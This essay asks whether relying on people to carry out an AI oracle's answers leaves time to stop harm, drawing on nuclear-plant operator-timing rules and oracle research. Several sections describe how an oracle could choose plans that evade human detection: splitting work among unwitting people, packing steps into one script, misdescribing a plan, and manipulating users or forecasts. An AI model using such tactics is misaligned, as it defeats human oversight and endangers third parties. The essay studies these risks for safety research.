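# Does relying on people to carry out an AI oracle's answers leave time to stop harm?

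## Oracles, the people who act for them, and the time margin

An oracle is an AI system that affects the world only through its answers to questions. It cannot move money, run a laboratory or log in to another computer. If someone asks an oracle for a plan, the plan takes effect only when people carry it out, step by step or in a single act. This is called human execution. An agent, by contrast, is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out itself.

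People act more slowly than software, and some researchers have seen this as a safeguard. Armstrong (2012) pointed out in *Tools versus agents* that people carrying out a harmful plan may realize what they are doing and stop midway. A bank, a supplier or the police may also step in before they finish. But the harm may become apparent only when stopping the plan no longer helps. Human execution may also not stay slow. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole, so users have a reason to take people out of the job. The value of the delay depends on how early somebody could tell that the plan is harmful and how long it would then take to stop it.

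### Oracles, tools and agents

The idea of confining a very capable AI to answering questions is older than today's chatbots. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then researchers at Oxford University, examined it at length in a 2012 paper, *Thinking Inside the Box*. In the same year Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an alternative, the "tool", in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was criticising an organisation that worked on how to give a superhuman AI the right goals, and he thought it had overlooked a simpler option. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

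Karnofsky set out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. An agent's second instruction is instead "Execute Action A." Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, named for the main objection to the idea, traces the phrase "tool AI" to Karnofsky's 2011 discussions with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute.

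Karnofsky did not regard a tool as an oracle. The oracles he had read about were either hostile AIs "trapped in a box" or AIs carefully designed to want to be helpful, whereas he thought a tool had no wants and so no reason to trick anyone. This claimed difference in what goes on inside the system matters a good deal for whether its answers can be trusted, but much less for delay, because both kinds of system rely on people to carry out their answers. If an oracle is defined by how it affects the world, a tool is one sort of oracle.

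*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level, defines oracles more narrowly, as systems that answer questions, possibly at a superhuman level, but pursue no goals of their own. That definition is too narrow here because an oracle could do harm by having aims that nobody meant to give it, and a definition should not rule that out before anyone has checked.

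The same model can be an oracle in a chat window and an agent in a program that holds a company's passwords. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, attribute agency to the whole arrangement of the model, the software that supplies its tools, memory and permissions, the environment, and the person or institution that delegates authority. A language model becomes a consequential agent when the surrounding software lets its outputs change something outside the model. Zhu and Cai describe delegated authority as a range, from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes the state of things. In the middle of that range, a person takes part by clicking "approve", but the software does the rest, so the delay is only as long as the person spends looking at the request.

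### The loop that runs through the user

People rarely stop at one answer. They ask the oracle a question, act on its answer, observe what happens, and include what they saw in the next question. After twenty rounds, the oracle has in effect steered a project.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat this loop as the way to turn a system without agency into one that has it. A user asks the system how to reach a goal, then keeps feeding it the observations that follow from each action. Their proposed question-answering system, Scientist AI, is designed to avoid this result by answering each query with no memory of earlier ones. But a user can restore the loop by keeping notes and pasting them into the next question, and useful work often needs the loop. In the research programme that Bengio and colleagues sketch, for example, the system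 proposes informative experiments, humans perform them, and the new data go back in for another round.

Genewein and colleagues describe an oracle that interacts with a persistent world as an agent "whose action space is text-output", with reduced controllability and action-bandwidth. A persistent world is one where the effects of one answer are still present when the next question arrives. An action space is the set of things a system can do, which for an oracle means the texts it can produce. Both reductions can be understood as limits of the people who carry out the answers. People get much less done in a day than software could, which lowers bandwidth, and they may not do what the text said, because they misread, improvise and refuse, which lowers controllability.

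The human delay limits an oracle's bandwidth, meaning the number of actions people can carry out for it in a given time, but not how much each action does. If the answer is a program, a person takes one action to run it, and the program may then take a million. So whether the delay slows down anything that matters depends on the kind of answer the oracle gives.

### What the answer asks people to do

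Suppose a firm asks an oracle how to reduce its losses from swings in exchange rates. The answer could be general advice, such as to hold less of its cash in one currency. The managers then have to work out what to sell, when and through whom, which is hard without some understanding of the advice. They spend much of the delay thinking, which is also when someone is likely to object.

The answer could instead be a list of instructions, such as twelve trades to make over a fortnight, with amounts and dates. Each trade is a human step, an action that a person must take before the plan can continue. The gaps between steps give people time to look at what has happened so far. But people need much less understanding to follow the instructions, because a clerk can place the seventh trade correctly without knowing what the twelve achieve together.

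An oracle's answer could also be a finished trading program, which buys and sells without anyone's help once somebody starts it. This is a released process, meaning one that runs at machine speed after a person starts it. Trading orders and signed transfers are also released processes. Armstrong expected answers to move toward this form. He suggested that the most efficient plan for a hard goal would probably come down to "type this sequence of commands". With a released process, all the delay from relying on people comes before it starts.

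Real answers mix these forms. One instruction in a list of forty may be to run a script, and if the harm lies in the script, the other thirty-nine steps give no protection, however slow they are. The number of human steps is therefore a poor guide to safety, which depends on whether any of them falls between the time the harm becomes visible and the time it becomes irreversible.

### Where the harm comes from

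A plan can be harmful because the oracle made an honest mistake. Karnofsky acknowledged that even a tool with no motives may misinterpret a question, score the options badly and rank the wrong one first. In such cases, the people carrying out the plan want a good result and have no reason to hide a bad one, and nobody has arranged to conceal the problem. If the results begin to differ from what the answer predicted, they can correct course by changing or abandoning the plan.

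An oracle's answer can also be harmful because the user wants harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to build a dangerous new weapon. The oracle may be accurate and have no aims, but course correction then helps the harmful plan succeed, because the user watches for signs of failure and fixes them. That leaves third-party intervention by someone who neither asked the question nor carries out the answer, such as a company, a bank or the police. Third parties usually see less of the plan than the user does, and see it later.

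The hardest source of harm to reason about is an oracle with aims of its own. Its designers need not be malicious, and perhaps need not intend it to have those aims. Genewein and colleagues consider an oracle whose only objective is to keep its future prediction errors small. That objective creates an implicit incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. Bengio and colleagues add a subtler case, in which a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts. Several different forecasts may then each come true if the oracle gives them, so even an oracle that only predicts correctly can determine which outcome occurs by giving one forecast rather than another.

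Here the users mean well but may misunderstand what they are doing. Armstrong worried that because people cannot check a long technical plan line by line, they judge it by the description that comes with it. A badly chosen standard for descriptions could then put a lethal plan, described as a cure, at the top of the list. People can still correct course, but they start late because those closest to the plan have a reassuring explanation for the early signs of harm.

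The same delay can thus help a great deal in catching a mistake but do very little to stop a determined user. Anyone estimating its value has to specify who might cause the harm and who would stop it.

### The time margin

The time available to stop a harmful plan is the part of the delay between the recognisable sign and the point of no return. The recognisable sign is the first event from which a watcher could tell that the plan is harmful, such as an odd purchase, an unexpected reading, or a sentence in the oracle's answer. The point of no return is the moment after which stopping the plan no longer prevents most of the harm.

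Against it stands the time needed, which is the time it takes to notice, understand, decide and act against the plan. The time margin M is the difference:

M = time available − (notice + understand + decide + act)

The delay protects only if M is positive.

This formula does not include the total length of the plan. Time before the first recognisable sign doesn't help, because nobody yet has a reason to stop the plan, and time after the point of no return is too late. If the first sign of a two-year plan comes an hour before the damage, people have an hour to stop it. The time available can also be longer than the plan. A bank transfer takes a moment to sign, but if the bank holds the money until the next day, the point of no return comes a day after the last human step.

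M also differs from one watcher to another. An engineer who is carrying out the plan may see the sign on the third day and can act by stopping work. A supplier may not see it until the second week and then has to find out whom to call. One watcher with a positive margin is enough if that watcher acts, so the margin that matters is the largest one among the people willing to intervene. If the engineer is the user and wants the harm, the engineer's margin no longer counts, and only the supplier's is left.

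Three invented cases show how the terms behave. They are illustrations, and nothing in them comes from a real incident.

Suppose a plan takes people six weeks to carry out and becomes irreversible only at the end. At the end of week two, an order for equipment makes the plan's purpose recognisable, leaving 28 days to stop it. If a watcher needs two days to notice the order, three to understand it, three to get a decision and two to have the work stopped, the response takes ten days and the margin is 18. That margin is comfortable because the plan becomes recognisable long before it becomes irreversible, not because it takes six weeks. If the irreversible step came on day 20 instead of day 42, the same six-week plan would leave only six days to respond, a margin of minus four.

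Suppose the oracle instead delivers the same plan as a program that starts with one keypress and finishes in ten minutes. The first sign appears when the program begins to run. People then have ten minutes to respond but need ten days, so the margin is negative by almost ten days. Even a response a hundred times faster would take about two hours and 24 minutes, which is still too long. The harm therefore has to be stopped before the keypress. If a careful reader could recognise the harm in the code, the time available starts when the answer arrives, and the user can extend it by waiting to run the program. This works only if the code is readable and someone insists on reading it.

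In the last case, a harmful plan becomes recognisable eight months before its point of no return. Several people notice it within a week and understand it within a month, but nobody decides to act, because each thinks the matter is someone else's responsibility or because the plan is too profitable to give up. Deciding is one of the four parts of the time needed, so if it never happens, the time needed is unlimited and the margin is negative however much time is available. A delay imposed from outside can lengthen the time available, but it doesn't make anyone decide.

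### The same subtraction in nuclear safety

Engineers face this comparison whenever they consider relying on a person for a safety function. At a nuclear plant, some faults trigger automatic equipment, while for others the safety analysis relies on an operator to open a valve or start a pump. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, calls this "crediting" the operator's action. Its guidance for reviewers (NRC, 2016) requires a demonstration that the time available is greater than the time the operators need, and that they can perform the action correctly and reliably within the time available.

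The two times come from separate analyses. The applicant estimates the time available from how the plant responds to the fault, and the time required from how long people take to complete steps such as acknowledging an alarm, selecting a procedure and verifying that a valve is open. The time required also includes diagnosis, communication and the walk to the equipment.

NRC requires the applicant to show that the time available exceeds the time required by an adequate margin, one that allows for uncertainty in the estimates. One acceptable method is to make the margin as long as the slowest recovery from any single credible operator error. If the margin is small, such as less than 30 minutes, staff review the case more closely and look for at least two methods of validating the analysis. Operating crews then simulate the event in real time. Their average time may not exceed the estimated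 time required, and each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available. If no manual strategy succeeds, the guidance is to consider automation.

An earlier NRC guide to fires at nuclear plants, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), explains why the extra time is necessary. It distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable. Drills also leave out problems that may arise in a real fire, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke that slows people down, or an operator who is at the far end of the site when needed. Crews also differ in strength, memory and how they handle pressure. The 18 days in the six-week illustration are similarly doubtful because they depend on a ten-day response that nobody has rehearsed.

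The guide measures available time from the cue for an action to the adverse consequences if nobody takes it. *Operator Response Time*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plant, ends this period earlier, when action is required to prevent the consequences. The point of no return is closer to EEMUA's endpoint, because harm can become unavoidable well before it occurs. The American Nuclear Society also has an industry standard on the subject, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

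The parts of the time needed have counterparts in an NRC review of research on human cognition, which divided performance in the control room into noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. Teamwork has no separate term in the formula for M, but it can lengthen all the other parts, especially when the person who notices a harmful plan has no power to stop it and must first persuade someone who does.

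A control room crew has advantages that the people around an oracle lack. Engineers have installed an alarm for the fault, the crew has practised a written procedure, and analysts can calculate the time available in advance because the physics of the plant sets it. A plan that nobody has seen yet has no alarm or practised crew, and the time available depends on what the answer contains. The same standard of proof can still apply. NRC does not credit an operator's action just because operators are generally capable and usually have time to respond. It requires estimates of the time available and the time needed for the particular action, with supporting evidence. Anyone who relies on human execution to make an oracle safe needs the same two estimates, made separately for advice, instructions and ready-to-run programs.

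## The case that human execution buys time

The researchers who first defended human execution as a safeguard pointed to features of human work that could give people enough time to stop a harmful plan, or let them stop it quickly. These researchers did not estimate times in the way NRC requires.

### Stopping partway through

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong gives the example of a plan to kill a list of people one after another. An agent could kill everyone on the list, but people following the plan would grow suspicious after the first two deaths and stop, even if its wording had disguised what it was.

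Armstrong also reasoned that if a tool ranked plans by how well they would work when people carried them out, a plan that people would abandon would rank low, so the tool would never propose it. People's readiness to stop would then protect them without their having to stop anything. One reader of the essay commented that considering what people will accept might make an oracle's plans more reasonable. Armstrong was less hopeful, and concluded that the tool would favour plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late.

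The example works partly because the harm is spread evenly over the plan. Suppose the list has 100 names and people carry out one step a day. They can recognise the plan on day two, and stopping it would prevent most of the deaths until day 50, so they have 48 days to act. They also need little time, because the people who notice are the ones doing the work and can simply stop. If the first 99 steps were ordinary purchases and the last one released a pathogen, the same people working at the same pace might have no reason to object for 99 days.

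### Feedback before the first step

Karnofsky's argument is mostly about what happens before anyone acts. In an email exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed an imaginary "Google Maps AGI", a system with general intelligence that plans the way Google Maps finds routes. Karnofsky sketched it as a short program whose last command is to report the best action it has found. The report would break the action into parts and show predictions for different times and under different assumptions. The user could then add a constraint and ask again. Nobody has carried out any of the plan during these rounds, so the user can take as long as necessary.

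The report would also help once people began to act. If it predicts what they should see on day ten and they see something else, they have a sign that something is wrong, which they would otherwise have lacked. This protects well against an honest mistake, but less well against an oracle with its own aims, which could predict the early results accurately and misdescribe only the last one.

In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of his 2012 critique, Karnofsky wanted a tool that lacks information to explain what data to collect and why, rather than collect it itself. He also thought people could let the system skip particular reviews of these proposals once the steps clearly worked as intended. That is a sensible way to save effort, but it means a system with a good record gets less scrutiny.

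In his exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky expected the arrangement to be safe if the user had good intentions, particularly if the user let other people impose checks, but dangerous if the user was greedy or malicious. He imagined an owner who was confident of at least a week's lead over everyone else and immediately asked for superweapons. Karnofsky thought a week would be plenty of time to build an insurmountable advantage. People would still carry out the plan, but outsiders would have only days to discover it and respond.

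### Answers that people can check and undo

In their 2012 oracle paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised people to prefer problems whose solutions can be checked, understood and reversed. If people can check an answer before using it, they may spot a sign of harm before taking the first step. If they can understand the answer, they need less time to work out what something odd means. If they can reverse its effects, the point of no return comes later. For example, an office that can restore yesterday's settings from a backup can undo a bad change without anyone knowing what was wrong with it.

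Three limits narrow what an oracle is useful for. Nobody can recall a published weapon recipe or take a drug back out of a patient. A check covers only the property someone thought to test, so a drug may lower blood pressure as promised and damage the liver years later. Being able to reverse a step doesn't help if the only person who can do it is a user who wants the harm.

Limiting an oracle's output makes any attempt at manipulation take longer, according to the same paper. Suppose, for illustration, that it would take 50,000 words to talk a user into something dangerous. An oracle limited to 100 words an answer would need 500 answers, or 50 days at ten answers a day. During that time the user may grow suspicious, talk to a colleague or be replaced. The limit also makes it harder for the oracle to supply a released process, because a long program won't fit in an answer.

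But output limits slow persuasion much more than they slow harm. A user who already trusts the oracle may need only one word, such as "sell", to act. Short answers also leave less room for explanation, so a strict limit can make an answer harder to understand and check.

### A rule that keeps people involved

These arguments assume that people will keep carrying out the oracle's answers themselves. In *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes responded to the objection in Gwern's essay that even if someone built a safe oracle, others would build agents because agents do more and work faster. Byrnes replied that every safe design will have a more powerful and less safe rival, so at some point people will have to agree not to build the rival. He thought oracles were a good place to stop because they could already provide much of the benefit, including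 advice on building better oracles, which people would then put into practice themselves.

Byrnes thought such an agreement would be easier to keep for oracles than for cautious agents. His proposed rule was "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." Outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying this, whereas they would struggle to decide whether an agent was cautious enough. The rule would also be technically harder to break. A rogue employee might easily alter an agent so that it stopped asking for permission. Turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more work, though Byrnes was unsure how much.

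None of this is an argument about time. Auditors who confirm that a system only displays text have confirmed that people carry out its answers, but not that they do so slowly or think about them first. An employee who pastes commands from the screen all day complies with the rule. A reader similarly objected to Byrnes that people who are technically in the loop may make little difference in practice. The essay also assumes that researchers have already built oracles that give honest, non-manipulative answers, which leaves out one of the main reasons for wanting a delay. Byrnes marked the essay as low confidence, and added in 2022 that it had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. The rule is still relevant to the delay, because people can slow a plan down only if they are involved in carrying it out.

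### Slow institutions

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case that people are slow to put AI to use. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to use those products, and adapting firms, norms and laws each have their own speed limits. Narayanan's slides of the same title list some of these limits, including the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably, the time users take to learn, and the need to reorganise firms. The essay compares AI with electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station to show up in productivity figures because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

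One of its examples is close to an oracle. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool that predicts which hospital patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and leaves treatment to the doctors. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One input used to develop it was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer. Use in hospitals exposed a mistake that testing had missed, as we would expect on this view, but too late for any patient harmed by a missed alert.

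Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They also count existing institutional controls, such as financial controls and safety regulation, as layers of protection against an AI with the wrong aims. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain from a more capable system to its effects on society, with "many points of leverage". They argue that an AI cannot remove many of the limits by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside it.

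*AI is not normal technology* disputes this pace, arguing that AI is more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out another reply, that very capable systems might adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that delay their own adoption. An oracle could help by advising its users on how to get approval or reorganise a department. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

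Even if diffusion through the whole economy is slow, that does not settle how long one plan takes. A harmful plan may need only three people and a laboratory, and those people do not have to wait for other firms to reorganise. A supplier's check on buyers, a bank's review of a payment or an inspector's visit might slow them down, if the plan has to pass such a control. The argument from institutions is therefore strongest for plans that need permission from outsiders.

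Narayanan and Kapoor also don't favour having a person approve everything. They think that in most cases the person would either approve actions without properly checking them, or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and reversible actions. Their analysis excludes military AI, which covers some of the settings where delay would matter most.

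### What a human step contributes

These arguments rest on four features of human steps, illustrated by the earlier example of a firm placing twelve currency trades over a fortnight. Each trade takes time, leaves traces such as an order at the broker and an entry in the accounts, and needs a clerk who is willing to place it. The managers can also see its results before the next trade. How much each feature helps depends on where the harm comes from.

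| Feature of a human step | The oracle made a mistake | The user wants harm | The oracle has aims of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes time | Gives the people involved time to correct the plan | Gives outsiders time to act, if they have noticed | Helps only if a sign appears early enough |
| It leaves traces | Helps people find the error | Often the outsiders' only source of signs | Helps people who doubt the oracle's explanation |
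| It needs a willing person | People stop when they see the error | Helpers may refuse, but a user acting alone will not | People may refuse, unless a false description reassures them |
| It shows results before the next step | The best protection of the four | Helps the user repair the harmful plan | Helps little if the early results look good |

Extra time helps only in combination with one of the other features. Two weeks between the first trade and the last protects nobody if no one looks at the accounts. Refusal is unusual because it needs hardly any time. A clerk can stop the seventh trade by declining to place it, without first persuading a superior or calling the police. But the protection lasts only until the user finds another clerk. If that takes an afternoon, the refusal delays the trade by an afternoon, unless the clerk also tells someone.

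### Splitting the plan

A plan's author can weaken several of these protections at once by dividing the work among people who each see only a harmless part. Armstrong expected real plans to contain steps such as funding a research lab or emailing a politician, which would not alarm the people doing them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about AI models and phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords. An attacker may search social media profiles, pick targets and write a personal message to each. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, because only the attacker knows how the email fits with the other steps. A freelance copywriter hired to write the same email would lack that context too.

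Splitting the work among different people removes most of the value of needing willing people, because they have no reason to refuse. It also makes intermediate results less informative, since each person sees only whether their own part went well. This would resemble giving each name on Armstrong's list to a different person, except that people can recognise murder from a single step but can't recognise a harmful plan from a single email.

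The obvious reply is that splitting a plan involves more people, more handovers and more records. Fifty people working in sequence need 49 handovers, and at half a day each these add more than three weeks. There are also more people who might notice something. If each of n people independently has a probability p of recognising the harm and reporting it, the probability that at least one does so is:

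1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 50 people each have a 2% chance of detecting the harm and objecting, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. But splitting the plan among more people also lowers each person's chance, because each sees less of it. If that chance falls to 0.1%, the total is only about 5%, far lower than the 50% chance that one person who sees the whole plan might have. Adding people therefore helps only if each person's chance does not fall too far. The calculation also assumes that the chances are independent, which can make the total too high, since one convincing cover story could mislead all 50 people.

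Dividing the work among many people may not add time either. If the parts do not depend on each other, fifty people can work on them at once and finish sooner than one person could. Many handovers are ordinary purchases that nobody would question. Fifty firms may hold the records, and none has a reason or a legal right to see the others' files. If the parts come together only at the end, their assembly may be the first recognisable sign of danger, just before it is too late to stop the harm.

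Relying on people to carry out a plan is more likely to leave time to stop harm when some part of the plan is recognisably dangerous by itself, or when the same people have to handle the different parts. Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences against AI-assisted biological weapons at the stages where people buy materials and suppliers screen orders. A supplier may recognise a dangerous order without knowing the rest of the plan. If the buyer splits that order among several suppliers, each may see something harmless unless they compare their orders.

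## The case that plans can be chosen to outlast the delay

The second step of Armstrong's argument in *Tools versus agents* is that if an oracle ranks plans by whether they will succeed, the top plans will be ones people will finish. Many may be good plans that nobody has a reason to stop. Others may be harmful plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late, and a ranking by success does not separate the two. For example, a buyer might split a dangerous order among several suppliers to hide its purpose, but an oracle could propose the same split without any intent to hide it, because the split order is more likely to go through.

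This makes the average plan a poor guide to the one the oracle proposes. Suppose people would catch 99% of the harmful plans for reaching some goal. If an oracle proposed one of these plans at random, people would fail to catch it one time in a hundred. If it compared 1,000 of them, about ten would be plans that people would miss, and those ten would have an advantage in the ranking. The chance that the 1,000 include at least one such plan is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

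### Two plans compared

An oracle that ranks plans by their expected result could score each one like this:

score = V × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

V is the value of the finished plan, measured by the user's goal. Each p is the chance that someone recognises the harm at that human step and stops the plan. The formula treats the steps as independent and assigns zero value to an unfinished plan. The following example applies it to two invented plans, both harmful.

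| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps | 10 | 3, all harmless-looking |
| Chance that people stop the plan at each step | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that people finish the plan | 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% | 0.98³ ≈ 94% |
| Worth if finished | 5 | 1 |
| Score | 0.54 | 0.94 |

Plan B ranks first, although plan A would be worth five times as much. An agent that nobody could interrupt would choose plan A and get the full 5. The delay therefore pushed the choice toward a less valuable plan, even though people would hardly ever stop plan B. If harm rises in proportion to worth, this greatly reduces harm. But harm and worth may be unrelated. If the goal is profit, plan B could earn a fifth as much as plan A and poison the same river.

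People stop plan A about 90% of the time, but they stop plan B, the one they would receive, only about 6% of the time. Testing the safeguard on plan A would therefore make it seem far more reliable than it is.

Monitoring would have to improve a lot to change the ranking. If people became five times as likely to stop plan B at each step, they would still finish it 73% of the time, and it would still rank first. The chance of stopping it would have to reach about 19% per step, almost the same as for plan A, before plan A overtook it. Training people to recognise only the obvious steps would lower plan A's score and leave plan B's unchanged. The oracle would also propose plan A if it were worth more than about 8.8 times as much as plan B, even though people would probably stop it.

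The oracle might also find a way to keep plan A's value and remove most of the chances to stop it. If it turns all ten steps into one script, a released process, and people reading the script recognise the harm 20% of the time, plan A's score rises from 0.54 to 4, well above plan B's.

People may be unlikely to stop a plan because they see no recognisable sign of harm, or because they see one but don't have enough time to act. The formula treats these cases alike. Ranking plans by success therefore favours those with a small or negative time margin, whether the harm is hard to see or just happens quickly.

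### The description that comes with the plan

Whether people stop a plan depends partly on how the oracle describes it, so Armstrong thought the ability to summarise a plan properly was "nearly the entirety of the problem".

Armstrong saw no easy way to develop that ability with the oracle's help. People can't ask for several summaries and choose the best, because they don't know what plan each one describes. They could train the oracle on toy problems, where they know the right summary, but an oracle that summarizes small plans well may not do the same for plans that affect the whole world. That left spot checks, which he considered better than nothing but not much of a security measure.

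Checking the consequences directly can be just as hard. A chess program may recommend moving a pawn because it has searched billions of sequences of moves and scored the positions they lead to. No player can read all those sequences. If an oracle's answer is that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures a cancer, biologists may be unable to work out how the protein will behave in a patient. They can make the protein and test it, but then they have begun to carry out the plan.

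Requiring answers that people can understand is not enough to prevent harm, because a clear and accurate answer can still cause it. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* describes a patient who asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that the patient will soon die, and the patient, in despair, commits suicide. The builders might have told the system to prefer answers that are technically correct and cost little, and this answer meets both conditions. The system's calculation does not include the suicide, and a fact-checker would find nothing false in the answer.

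Some readers of Armstrong's essay objected that he had assumed an opaque system. One pointed out that programmers understand how a spam filter works even if they can't interpret every number in it, and another suggested using less capable AIs to monitor more capable ones. A third replied that most other machine learning methods were harder to interpret than that kind of filter. In their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that today's neural networks are not interpretable by default. They want their system to give explanations that a user can question part by part. If that worked, people would be more likely to recognise a suspicious step and would need less time to understand it, which would lower plan B's score.

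### Who does the ranking

The argument works only if someone or something ranks plans by what happens after people receive them. Karnofsky's tool may not do this. Armstrong's readers disagreed about whether such a tool reports the plans that would work best if people carried them out, or chooses its report so that the best result follows once people have read it. On the first reading, plan A ranks first because the calculation leaves out the chance that people will stop. People start plan A and usually abandon it, so the delay protects them as its defenders hoped. On the second reading, the calculation includes that chance, and plan B ranks first.

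Users have good reasons to want the second kind of ranking. A firm has little use for a plan its staff will abandon, so it will ask how likely they are to finish each one. Once the oracle reports 11% for plan A and 94% for plan B, the firm can do the multiplication itself. The firm still ends up with plan B, even though the oracle has made only accurate predictions.

A user who wants to cause harm can ask the oracle for a plan that nobody will notice. If the oracle refuses to propose one, the user can write 50 plans, ask how likely a bank is to question each, and pick the one with the lowest probability. The selection argument then applies in full, regardless of how the oracle works internally.

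If developers train a system by rewarding it when its users' projects succeed, they also favour answers that people follow to the end, even if nobody asks for a ranking. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) warn in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that an oracle rewarded for several answers together might give answers that are each safe but dangerous in combination. They would therefore settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question. Armstrong had also noticed that most plans would work better with the oracle's supervision, so a ranking by success favours plans that bring people back for more advice.

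### An oracle judged only on truth

One reply to Armstrong is to build an oracle with no goal that depends on whether anyone finishes a plan. This reply came up in an online discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues. One reader had claimed that a system is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. Another answered that powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An agent's output therefore has to change with how people will respond, while an oracle's answer doesn't have to if truth alone decides it.

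To test this, suppose the firm hires a second auditor, who is more likely to notice plan A. An oracle that ranks plans by success may switch its recommendation to plan B. If someone asks about plan A, an oracle judged only on truth lowers its estimate of the chance that people will finish it, but doesn't look for a plan that the auditor will miss.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training might produce such an oracle. Developers would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward, penalise or select a version because of what happened after people read its answers. The oracle could still predict that people will abandon plan A, but training would never have favoured it for getting them to finish a plan. Separate software would also estimate the harm from releasing each answer and withhold those above a risk threshold.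 This check happens before people start carrying out an answer, so it doesn't depend on the delay.

The 2026 paper proves a limit on how often this training would produce a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof groups all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R and C are both small but does not measure either. It sets requirements for preparing the training data but does not supply a finished method. The argument applies to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large errors, not to honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or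 computing power, or to people who use an honest predictor to do harm.

Participants in the online discussion doubted that the line between agents and other systems was so sharp. One pointed out that people often act on answers very directly, for example by asking what code to put into a robot and then installing it. Another thought a very capable system might find several accounts of the world that fit all the data, and could influence people undetected by choosing which one to answer from. A defender of the approach replied that the danger is a matter of degree. In the defender's view, training a system for years on a company's share price would almost certainly produce a powerful agent, judging each answer by itself makes one much less likely, and the reinforcement learning used on current language models falls somewhere in between. So the reply from truth does not extend to an ordinary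 chatbot trained to give answers people like.

Bengio and his co-authors also warn in their 2025 paper that asking for plans can bring the problem back. If the system generates plans that are likely to reach a goal, they write, it may behave much like one that maximises a reward, and may then find loopholes in the safety conditions when the goal is hard to achieve within them.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

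The 2025 paper concedes that even an oracle that only makes forecasts affects the world through its users, so one could view it as an agent that acts indirectly. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody hears a forecast. If investors hear one, the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 is therefore wrong, because it produces a profit of 7.8. The forecast that comes true is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

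In that example only one forecast comes true, but there can be several. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will see the answer. An answer of 10% would make them hold back, while 90% would attract money and effort, so either forecast would prove correct. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the real example of prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a partner, where a low probability may put off potential partners by suggesting a hidden flaw. Telling the oracle to pick whichever true forecast is better for people gives it a goal, which we hoped to avoid by using an oracle.

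Such forecasts also make it harder to correct course, because the events they cause match the prediction. The founder who heard 10% sees her company fail as predicted, and however long the failure takes, she has no sign that another answer would have saved it.

Heitzig would remove the oracle's choice by having it report a range that a mathematical rule fixes in advance. In simple cases, one end of the range is what would happen if the oracle declined to answer, and the other is the figure people would reach by asking again after each reaction. For the company above, the ends are 6 and 10.5, if investors' response to a range falls between their responses to its two ends. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues would instead let the surrounding software choose between forecasts that would come true if reported, using written criteria that people can audit.

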